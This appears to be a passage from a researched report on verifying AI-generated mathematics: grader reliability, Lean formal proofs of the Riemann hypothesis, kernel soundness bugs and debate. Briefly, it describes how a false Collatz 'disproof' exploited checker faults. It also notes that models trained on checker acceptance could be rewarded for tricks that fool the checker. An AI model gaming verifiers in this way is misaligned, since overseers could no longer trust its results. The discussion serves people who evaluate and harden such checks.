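Across the 14 models that graded both ways, kappa averaged 0.39 with the reference material and 0.32 without it. Ten models did better with the material and four did worse. With it, 18 of the 20 models were too generous on average, while without it, 11 of the 14 were too harsh. Some of that harshness may come from not knowing how many points the marking scheme gives a half-finished argument, rather than from finding errors.

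The most striking reversals came from the weaker models. One solution to the third problem defined the wrong network of roads at the start, and the experts gave it 0 points. Without the marking scheme, Qwen3-8B called the solution fundamentally flawed and gave it an average of 0.85 points over 16 attempts, but the average rose to 5.75 with the scheme. It then awarded points for showing that the network was connected and could be drawn without crossings, claims it had rejected without the scheme. Kimi K2.5 gave another worthless proof an average of 0.69 points without the scheme and full marks on all 16 attempts with it.

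Ospanov and colleagues picked these cases for their large gaps, so they are not typical. They suggest that small models match the words of the scheme to the words of the proof, so a wrong proof that invokes the right theorem in the right place earns most of the points. A model asked for one overall grade has to consider how an early mistake affects everything after it.

Repeating the grading did little to correct this leniency. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, and a majority vote was no more accurate than a single attempt. The model gave one solution full marks every time, although the experts gave it a 5. In one attempt, it identified the error but treated it as a typo.

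A different procedure worked better, raising Gemini's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. The model had to defend each grade from 0 to 7 in a separate call, and it then scored how well each defence held up against the solution. This may have helped for the same reason as the two-sided explanations in the exam-problem study, because the model had to produce the case against a proof it would otherwise have approved. The procedure still needs a reference solution.

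Pooling verdicts from different models has limits too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checking, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. It also reports that surface features, such as a stock opening phrase, can lead AI judges to accept bad answers.

### Whether small models are enough

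Checking a proof should be easier than finding one, so a cheap model might be able to check the work of an expensive one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two leading models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller ones that anyone can download. The models judged whether AI-written proofs of olympiad problems were correct. Human experts had already graded the proofs.

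The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs that a grader accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. A grader that accepts every proof scores 50%. The models scored from 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) to 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). If each model had the same error rate on correct and flawed proofs, Qwen would be about 3 times as likely to accept a correct proof as a flawed one, and Gemini about 7 times as likely.

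The true ratio is probably lower for the small models, because their extra errors were mostly false acceptances. They accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading models, while the two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. The small models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

Naik and colleagues found two common ways for a model to miss an error when grading a proof. Sometimes it repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it filled a gap with its own argument, then credited the proof with that argument. One of their prompts uses this gap-filling by having the model repair the proof and reject the original if the repair is more than trivial.

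Prompt wording affected the leading models too. A strict prompt requiring step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 percentage points because the model rejected many correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues had an AI coding agent develop 12 prompts for the small model GPT-OSS-120B. Using all 12, the model identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. Another AI model had labelled the errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of its labels by hand. The prompts were also too strict to use on their own, and some led the model to reject more than a third of correct proofs.

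The agent therefore developed a second set, in which a general prompt runs five times and seven specialised prompts run once each. The set accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were favourable. On one of the three collections of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the leading models. A small model can thus be enough to judge olympiad proofs, though it needs 12 calls per proof and carefully chosen prompts.

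### Why a rejection can mean more than an acceptance

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call a checker *one-sided* if its rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not. Program tests are one-sided because a failed test shows that the program is wrong, but a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. The researchers measured this pattern for three kinds of checker, including a small language model that searched its own answers to olympiad problems for errors without seeing the right answer.

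The table gives their figures for the smaller of two models, Qwen3-4B. The likelihood ratios follow from those figures.

| Checker | Wrong answers it rejected | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests programs | 91.3% | 100% | 20.7% | 11 |
| Public tests, LiveCodeBench programs | 89.2% | 100% | 24.0% | 9.3 |
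| Public tests, TACO programs | 87.9% | 100% | 64.5% | 8.3 |
| Format and rule checks, logic puzzles | 34.8% | 100% | 73.0% | 1.5 |
| The model itself, olympiad answers | 12.5% | 95.8% | 46.3% | 1.1 |

The larger model, Qwen3-8B, caught only 8.8% of its own wrong olympiad answers, while public tests caught 82 to 91% of the two models' wrong programs. Both models rejected fewer than 1% of their right olympiad answers, so the few answers they rejected were almost always wrong. But their acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was right. About half of all Qwen3-4B's answers were right, compared with 54% of those it accepted.

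The TACO tests caught errors far better than the model's self-check did, but most of the programs that passed them were still wrong because so few were right to begin with. Only about 6% of all the model's TACO programs were right, compared with 35% of those that passed the tests.

One-sided checkers can still be useful in training. Xu and colleagues trained models to avoid rejected answers without rewarding accepted ones. The share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 46.9% to 52.9%, averaged over the five problem sets. A standard method that also rewarded accepted answers reached 48.9%. On the olympiad problems, where the checker rejected few answers, the gain was only 1.6 points.

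### When the rejection is the mistake

These self-checking models were small and very lenient, but other graders are too strict. Gupta and Joshi describe one that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Another, which worked without reference answers, rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. As the model writing the answers improved, the share of wrong answers this grader rejected fell from 68% to 17%. Such a grader is least reliable on difficult work by strong models, where people most need help.

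After OpenAI released mathematical results in October, the mathematician Melissa Lee of Monash University asked the chatbot GPT-5.6 Sol about them. It called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite as a proof without a complete expert audit. Lee described the reply in an article for The Conversation, which Information Age republished as *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

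Lee did not name the result the chatbot dismissed, so we cannot check whether it was later withdrawn. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a single sign error caused OpenAI's three withdrawals. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* notes that the company had produced formal versions of 300 of the results. If the dismissed result is one of the hundreds that still stand, the chatbot wrongly rejected it.

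A reader who didn't know which result the chatbot had rejected still had reason to discount its verdict. Suppose 5% of the results were invalid, and the chatbot would reject 90% of the invalid results and 49% of the valid ones, where 49% is the rate Gupta and Joshi report for hard problems. Then only about 9% of the results it rejected would be invalid. A rejection that identifies a particular false step is much better evidence, because a mathematician can check that step, but the words Lee quoted do not identify one.

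### Finding errors in research papers

Research papers give graders longer arguments to check, with mistakes that nobody planted. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors and said where they were, 109 errors in all. One paper's authors wrote that a lemma's proof was wrong and that they no longer knew whether their main result was true.

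The researchers compared two methods. In the first, a grader read the whole paper and listed its errors. In the second, a model first rewrote the paper as a set of short blocks, each with its assumptions, conclusion and proof, and then checked each block separately. For example, one olympiad proof had shown that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. The grader noticed the error when the earlier result was stated beside the lemma. Stating the assumptions this way also addresses the problem of missing evidence in Ought's film-review experiment.

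With GPT-5.4 mini as the grader, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors even when the researchers combined the findings of eight runs, though the block method did better. The same model found about 90% of the errors in olympiad-level proofs written by AI systems. The errors in the papers were probably harder to find than average, since the papers' authors had missed them before posting. The researchers also counted a match whenever the grader identified the right location, so it could get credit for objecting to the right lemma for the wrong reason.

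The graders also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some may have been real errors that the authors never mentioned, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Either way, somebody has to check them. (What it is worth when a grader finds no error at all depends on how well it searched, which is a separate question.)

A smaller test avoided both problems. It used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems from a project called First Proof, in which mathematicians had refereed each proof and explained any errors. The researchers kept only proofs whose referees agreed on the overall verdict, and 13 of the 16 were flawed. In a single run, the stronger model GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 errors with the block method and 54% when it read the proof as a whole. With either method, about three-quarters of its objections were justified. More runs raised the share of errors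 found to 71% with the block method but barely raised it with whole-proof reading.

### Systems that certify some answers and decline the rest

A *certify-or-decline* grader certifies the answers whose arguments pass its checks and makes no claim about the others. Its *coverage* is the share of attempted questions on which it certifies an answer, and its *precision* is the share of certified answers that are correct.

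Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, built a system from several AI models. One model answers the question, and another rewrites the solution as a series of small changes to a list of established facts. Each change must rest on a citation, a calculation or a fact stated in the question. Other models then check each change. If a change fails the check, the system can try to repair it, and if the repairs also fail, the system does not certify an answer.

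The system attempted 185 expert-level questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. It certified answers to 105 and declined the other 80. Under strict marking against the answer key, 96 of the certified answers (91.4%) were right. Without checking, the answering model was right on 83.8% of the questions.

The system's declining to certify an answer was weak evidence that the answer was wrong, since the answering model had been right on 58 of the 80 declined questions. The system certified 63% of the model's right answers and 27% of its wrong ones, so a right answer was about 2.3 times as likely to be certified as a wrong one. The system's precision was high largely because the answering model was strong.

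Saldivar and Slivinski also report a precision of 100% under a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as right if the AI graders thought its disagreement with the key was defensible. That figure deserves little weight, because a panel of four AI judges clearly sided with the system on two of the nine disputed answers and with the key on one, and reached no clear verdict on the other six.

A much simpler method did just as well. The researchers asked two AI models to rate their confidence in every answer, and took each model's 105 highest-rated answers. Of these, 97 were right for one model and 98 for the other. The methods made different mistakes, so combining them helped. Of the 67 answers that all three approved, 65 were right.

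The step-by-step format had a clearer advantage on 95 arguments with a planted error, catching 90 of the errors while a single reading of the whole argument caught 79. Most of the difference came from unstated assumptions, where the step-by-step format caught 29 of 32 and the single reading caught 20. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. These results fit the purpose of the format, which makes unstated assumptions explicit but does not make arithmetic errors easier to see.

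Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, ran the same system on smaller, freely available models. On graduate-level science questions, it certified answers in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right, compared with 56.3% of unchecked first answers. Generating eight answers to each question and keeping the same share, those with the most agreement, used about as much output text, and 82.9% of the kept answers were right. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

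Many declines did not come from a judge. In a diagnostic run of 100 questions, 88 attempts finished without a technical failure, but in 52 of these the system failed to write the argument in the required form, so no judge saw it. A user who read the run's declines as rejections by a judge would have been wrong about most of them.

Certified answers were also more reliable than their arguments. Gupta and colleagues gave the 105 certified arguments to outside AI auditors that didn't have the answer key. Between 61 and 68% of the arguments passed, depending on how the auditors' verdicts were combined. One auditor rejected 25 arguments whose answers matched the key. Some of those rejections may be the auditor's mistakes, or may have occurred because it saw shortened versions of the arguments.

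The choice of auditor made a large difference. Smaller models accepted about 89 to 94% of the same arguments, but agreement between two of them had a kappa of only 0.04, so they mostly objected to different arguments. Kappa tends to be low when both judges accept nearly everything, but agreement this low still gives little reason to trust either model's objections without checking them.

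## Proofs checked by computer

Two AI graders can read the same proof and object to different steps. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, makes a stricter check possible. The author writes out every definition and step in Lean, producing a *formal proof*. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, then applies fixed rules to decide whether each step is valid. Lean is ordinary software and contains no language model.

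Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that programs work as intended, and its use soon spread to mathematical proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), now develops it. Mathematicians maintain Mathlib, a shared library of formal definitions and theorems. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says Lean appeals to mathematicians because it spares them much of the rechecking they do to find tiny errors that could invalidate a proof.

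### How Lean checks a proof

The formula $n^2+n+41$ does not always give a prime, because $n=40$ gives $41\times41$. In Lean, that claim and its proof take three lines:

```lean
theorem not_always_prime :
    ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) :=
  fun h => absurd (h 40) (by norm_num)
```

The part before `:=` is the *formal statement*, the claim written in Lean's notation. Here the claim is that not every natural number $n$ makes $n^2+n+41$ prime. The part after `:=` produces the *proof term*.

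In Lean, a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves. Just as 40 has the type "natural number", a proof that 41 is prime has the type "41 is prime". A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that every number has some property is a function that takes any number and returns a proof that the number has that property. "Not A" means A leads to a contradiction, so a proof of it is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof.

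The example works as follows:

1. Let `h` be a supposed proof that the formula always gives a prime.
2. Applying `h` to 40 gives a proof that $40^2+40+41$, or 1,681, is prime.
3. The command `norm_num` finds a proof that the same number is not prime.
4. `absurd` combines the two into a proof of `False`.

The kernel checks that every function in the finished term receives an object of the required type. If `norm_num` had returned a proof that 1,683 is not prime, the kernel would reject the term because the types would not match, even though that statement is true.

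Commands like `norm_num` are *tactics*, programs that search for part of a proof term and fill it in. Tactics can be long and complicated, and they may have bugs. A language model that writes Lean code is even less reliable. But the kernel checks the resulting proof term, so an evaluator doesn't have to trust the tactic, the model or the person who used them.

Besides the rules built into the kernel, most mathematics in Lean uses three standard *axioms*, statements that the system accepts without proof. One of them allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection. Authors can add their own axioms, and they can write `sorry` where a proof is missing, which Lean records as an extra axiom. A single command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader can find the unproved assumptions of even a million-line proof without searching through it.

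### What the evaluator must still judge

The kernel shows that a formal statement follows from certain axioms. The original claim is true if the formal statement expresses it, the axioms are true and the kernel worked correctly. If an accepted claim is false, at least one of these conditions failed, so among accepted claims

$$P(\text{claim false})\le P(\text{wrong statement})+P(\text{false axiom})+P(\text{kernel fault let it through})$$

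Checking the proof with ten more kernels reduces only the last term. If the formal statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, the sum stays above 1% however many kernels accept the proof.

A small omission can make a formal statement wrong. Fermat's last theorem is about *positive* whole numbers. Suppose someone writes in Lean that no natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3+1^3=1^3$, so the kernel would accept a one-line refutation of that statement, but this wouldn't refute Fermat's last theorem. Other Lean conventions can cause similar mistakes. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing any number by 0 gives 0.

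A formal statement also depends on the definitions of its terms, and a careless or dishonest author could change those. Lean's *Comparator* is an official tool for judging proofs from untrusted authors. The evaluator supplies the statement in a separate file. The tool checks that the submitted theorem has the same statement and definitions, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

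Extra axioms are legitimate if the author declares them, but the evaluator still has to check them. On November 29, 2026, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the newly proved Riemann hypothesis to zeta functions for some larger number systems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code compiled in an independent check, which also confirmed that it used exactly three declared outside results as axioms. Somebody still had to compare those axioms with the published theorems. An axiom that is slightly stronger than its source may be false, and a false axiom can make false statements provable.

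### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for complex numbers $s$ with real part greater than 1 is

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{4^s}+\cdots$$

and which extends in only one smooth way to every other complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would put tight limits on how irregularly the primes can be spread.

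On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found, but no ordinary paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. For comparison, Lean lists a 1.2-million-line formal disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, submitted in July. A person who read one line of the Riemann proof every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 12 years to finish.

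Alpöge's explanation was weak evidence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he took his account of Claude's part from a machine-written summary and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense". He added that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

The code could do that only if it proved the right statement. Fortunately, Mathlib already had a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described more than a year earlier. Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted it to suit their proof. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

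$$\text{if }\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\quad\text{and}\quad s\neq 1,\quad\text{then}\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The condition $s\neq1$ may look suspicious because the usual wording doesn't have it. It is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, even at 1, where the zeta function has none. Mathlib's definition gives a nonzero value at 1, so the condition excludes no zeros.

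A reader can also test Mathlib's definition of the zeta function without following its details. The library has a theorem that the function equals the infinite sum above wherever the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and another that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and only one function has both properties. Loeffler and Stoll also used their definitions to prove a theorem of Dirichlet about primes, and the proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been wrong.

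The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the formal statement and the proof were correct. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their joint statement. According to Menow's *Claude face à Riemann*, the communities checked that the formal statement expresses the problem, that the code compiles, that it proves the expected theorem, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled the code themselves by then, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

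Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. The table shows the log as of November 22, according to HeadTopics, unwire.hk and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

| Check | Problem it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | Broken or missing code | No errors |
| List the axioms | An unproved assumption, such as the hypothesis itself | Only the three standard axioms |
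| Compare the five main theorems with the intended statements | A changed or weakened claim | All five match |
| Run nanoda, a checker written in the language Rust | A fault in the official kernel | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| Run con-leche, another separately developed checker | A fault in the official kernel | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| Run lean4lean on every module | A fault in the official kernel | All passed, five of them after a limit on computing steps was raised |
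| Run the official kernel on the complete exported proof | Interference while the code was compiling | Still running |

The last check matters because Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a hostile program could interfere with the kernel. Exporting the proof as data avoids this, because the export contains the proof terms but no code to run. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the joint statement describes checks on such an export with several programs, including the official kernel. The unfinished run in Sutherland's log was therefore repeating a check already done.

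These checkers differ in how much assurance they add to the official kernel's check. lean4lean adds the least because it is derived from the official kernel and, as the Lean project acknowledges, probably shares some of its bugs. con-leche adds more because it and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Proving that a checker never accepts a contradiction requires assumptions beyond Lean's own, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system like Lean's cannot prove its own consistency.

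Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs at once. The evidence is in one respect stronger than that, because this proof would also have to trigger those bugs. But the article leaves out the possibility that the formal statement is wrong, which no number of kernels would reveal. Sutherland therefore also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. The five theorems also cover a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes zeta, but not every version mathematicians have proposed.

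On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, also written with Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that one, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines and the other, a compact version, has about 76,000. Both prove the same results as the original, which Alpöge acknowledged contained many unnecessary developments. On November 26, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished running checkers on the compact version and found no errors. At five seconds a line, a person could read the compact version in about 106 hours, although understanding it would take much longer.

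### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had accepted a worthless proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof", produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Lean's official kernel and nanoda both accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Every statement follows from `False`, including both the Collatz conjecture and its opposite, so the kernel's acceptance of the "disproof" did not show that it was correct. The developers posted a fix an hour after his report. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, describes these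 events in a postmortem excerpted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the kernel did not fully check the definitions of certain complicated data types before the fix. Exporting the proof did not protect against this fault, and Comparator was also vulnerable. nanoda did not have this fault, but an older version had a different one, which Kumar's file also exploited. Someone else had already reported that second fault, and nanoda's maintainers had fixed it shortly before.

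An ordinary mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger separate faults in two checkers, but a deliberate search is more likely to find a way past both. If training rewards a language model whenever a checker accepts its output, a trick that gets past the checker receives the same reward as a real proof. AI also helps people find such faults before a model exploits them. Less than a week before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) announced another fault, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a hostile program running alongside the kernel, so checking an inert export avoided the problem. A later Lean release fixed several more faults, including some that an export would not stop but an outside checker such as nanoda would.

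Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had similar bugs. Lean's kernel handles complicated data types directly, whereas Isabelle builds them from simpler principles outside its kernel. A smaller kernel has fewer places for such bugs, but it leaves more work to the software around it.

A reader's suspicion of an accepted proof should depend on what the reader believed beforehand. Suppose that, before July, a reader gave an AI-assisted project a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a real disproof of the Collatz conjecture and a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a false one that fooled both checkers. If both checkers then accepted a disproof, the odds would be 10 to 1 that it was false.

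The same reasoning applied to the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, but hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. thezvi quotes Claude's forecast of a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window. If only one kernel had accepted the proof, there would have been room for doubt. The later checks removed most of that doubt because they came after the July fixes and some used checkers with formal guarantees.

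The short version is some further evidence that the original proof did not depend on a kernel fault. A proof that exploits such a fault should become much shorter when condensed, as the Collatz file did, because the mathematics around the exploit is unnecessary. Sernau and colleagues had Claude's help and good reason to look for shortcuts, but their compact proof still took 76,000 lines. They might well have ended up with a page or two if the original had depended on a fault.

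### Does the paper give the same argument?

A formal proof often comes with an ordinary paper. The kernel checks only the formal proof, though readers tend to assume that it has also checked the argument in the paper. One example of how the two can differ involves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether solutions to these equations can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Anders Hansen's team examined the Lean proof and found that it differs from the argument in OpenAI's paper.

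If its formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, even if the paper contains errors. But the fact that the kernel accepts the Lean proof is no evidence that the paper's argument is sound. For example, a Lean proof could establish the value of the exam integral by a sound method while the accompanying text uses the invalid "one half" shortcut. A student who learned the shortcut from the text could get the next integral wrong. Similarly, a mathematician who borrows an estimate from the Navier–Stokes paper for a different problem has to check that estimate by hand.

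The paper may also mislead readers about what the formal proof shows. Readers who learn a theorem's conditions from the paper, such as what kind of force is allowed, may never check them against the Lean file.

A more basic problem is that some results have no formal proof at all. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and not all of the results had formal versions. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. A kernel would have rejected that error, so no complete formal proof could have followed the same argument. A formal proof by another route would have shown that the theorem was true, but the proof in the manuscript would still have been wrong.

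Closer co-operation between people and software can avoid some of these difficulties. Anthropic describes an earlier result about the zeta function, from August 2026, that Claude wrote up as a paper. Two of the company's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined Claude's work to understand it, while a third employee worked with Claude on a Lean version that passed Comparator. This gave readers both a check of the theorem and a human reading of the argument, though everyone involved worked for Anthropic, which built Claude.

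For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first and the explanations are following. With help from Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein has written an account that divides the argument into 15 steps. The November 22 version has 265 pages and leaves several intermediate results without a readable proof. Root.cz describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that let readers trace the argument back to the formal proof. AI did much of the writing, and no one has independently reviewed either account in full.

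Each of these accounts might be sound mathematics and still misdescribe the formal proof. This resembles the problem of faithfulness but is much easier to solve, because anyone can look up a step in the formal proof.

### Is a proof that no one can follow a source of knowledge?

Philosophers took up this question after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked because there were too many to check by hand.

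Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, formalisable and *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through all of it. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem. Tymoczko concluded that belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment, running a computer program, and that accepting the theorem meant changing what counts as a proof.

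Tymoczko illustrated the point with an imaginary community of mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs that the others can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check, and the others begin to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

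Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that being able to survey an argument helps us find out whether it is a proof, but isn't part of what makes it one. A valid derivation too long to read is still valid. I see no good objection to this as a point about proof, but it leaves open how anyone comes to know that an unread derivation is valid.

Formal proofs answer part of Tymoczko's worry. A mathematician who believed the Riemann hypothesis because Claude had output that it was true would be relying on "Simon says". Alpöge's readers instead had a proof term that they could check with programs Claude did not write. Georges Gonthier made the same improvement for the four-colour theorem in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean. Readers could then rely on a kernel that people also used for many unrelated proofs, rather than on programs written for this one theorem. Belief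 in either theorem still depends on a computer having worked correctly, so Tymoczko's experiment remains, but anybody can repeat it.

Kenny Easwaran proposed a different standard in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). A proof is *transferable* if a qualified reader can become convinced by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Some tests for prime numbers fail this standard. In one, each randomly chosen test number exposes a non-prime at least three-quarters of the time, so a non-prime has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing 20 tests. The person who chose the test numbers therefore has excellent evidence that a number that passes is prime. But someone who sees only a list of 20 successful tests has to trust that the author chose the test numbers at random rather than picking ones that would pass.

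Alpöge and Claude's proof meets half of this standard. Readers don't have to trust either of them, because they can download the code and run a checker. One checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. But readers don't become convinced by considering the steps, since nobody can work through 17 million lines. They can have the author's grounds for believing the theorem and still have no idea why it is true.

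Mathematicians disagreed about how much that matters. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. His complaint is about Alpöge's conduct and doesn't imply that the theorem is false. In the same report, James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct before the checks had finished. His main caution was that Lean might have verified something other than the intended claim. HeadTopics' *Anthropic KI und Levent Alpöge lösen Riemannsche Vermutung* reports Alpöge's defence that the computer checks far more strictly than he does, so an argument that passes its check would probably satisfy him too.

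Alpöge's defence is a good reason to believe the theorem. Hardwig required a chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence, and here it ends with people such as Sutherland and Rubinstein, who ran the checks and published the results. They know that the proof passes, and the formal statement is short enough for any number theorist to read. A tired reader can miss a sign in a 300-page paper, so it would be odd to accept that a mathematician can know a theorem by relying on a colleague's reading of one but deny that they know the hypothesis is true.

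Conrad's complaint has more force if the purpose of a proof is to explain. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas people had already toyed with. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he contrasts it with Alpöge and Claude's proof, which looked completely different to him at first glance. Rubinstein's account has begun to show what is new in the later proof. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by very high powers but cannot be very large. The tension between these two requirements leads to the exponent 1/2.

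The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. According to unwire.hk, the institute will consider an award only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians worldwide have generally accepted it.

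## Having a second AI argue against the first

Lean can check only arguments that someone has written in its language. For any other argument, an evaluator who can't find the flaws alone can have a second AI system look for them. The *debate* procedure that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) has four steps, and the judge may be a person or a weaker model:

1. Both debaters see the question.
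2. Each debater gives an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

Each debater's only goal is to win. Debate is mainly a training method. If models learn that honest answers win debates, developers can later ask for an answer without running a debate.

In a *consultancy*, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Researchers assign the consultant the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. Comparing the two procedures shows what the opponent adds. (The two-sided explanations in the exam-problem study had no opponent, because one model wrote both sides.)

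### Narrowing an argument to one step

Suppose two systems debate the exam integral, whose value is $\pi^2/4-2$. The dishonest debater defends $\pi^2/4+2$ with a page of working that the judge can't follow in full. The exchange might go like this:

1. The honest debater accepts the working down to the line $\frac{\pi^2}{4}-2\int_0^{\pi/2}x\sin x\,dx$ and asks for the value of the remaining integral.
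2. The dishonest debater answers −1, because no other value leads to $\pi^2/4+2$.
3. The honest debater points out that $x$ and $\sin x$ are both positive between 0 and $\pi/2$, so the integral can't be negative.

The judge only has to check the last point, which needs no integration. If the dishonest debater had answered 1 instead, the line would have given $\pi^2/4-2$.

The same narrowing can work outside mathematics. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical dispute over a large change to a program. The critic first claims that a function returns a wrong value, then that a call to a software library causes the error, and finally that the live system runs a different version of the library than the documentation lists. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

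### What a limited judge could decide

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved that with ideal debaters, who have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move, a judge who can do only quick checks could decide any question in *PSPACE*. This class contains every question that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, including all questions in NP and coNP.

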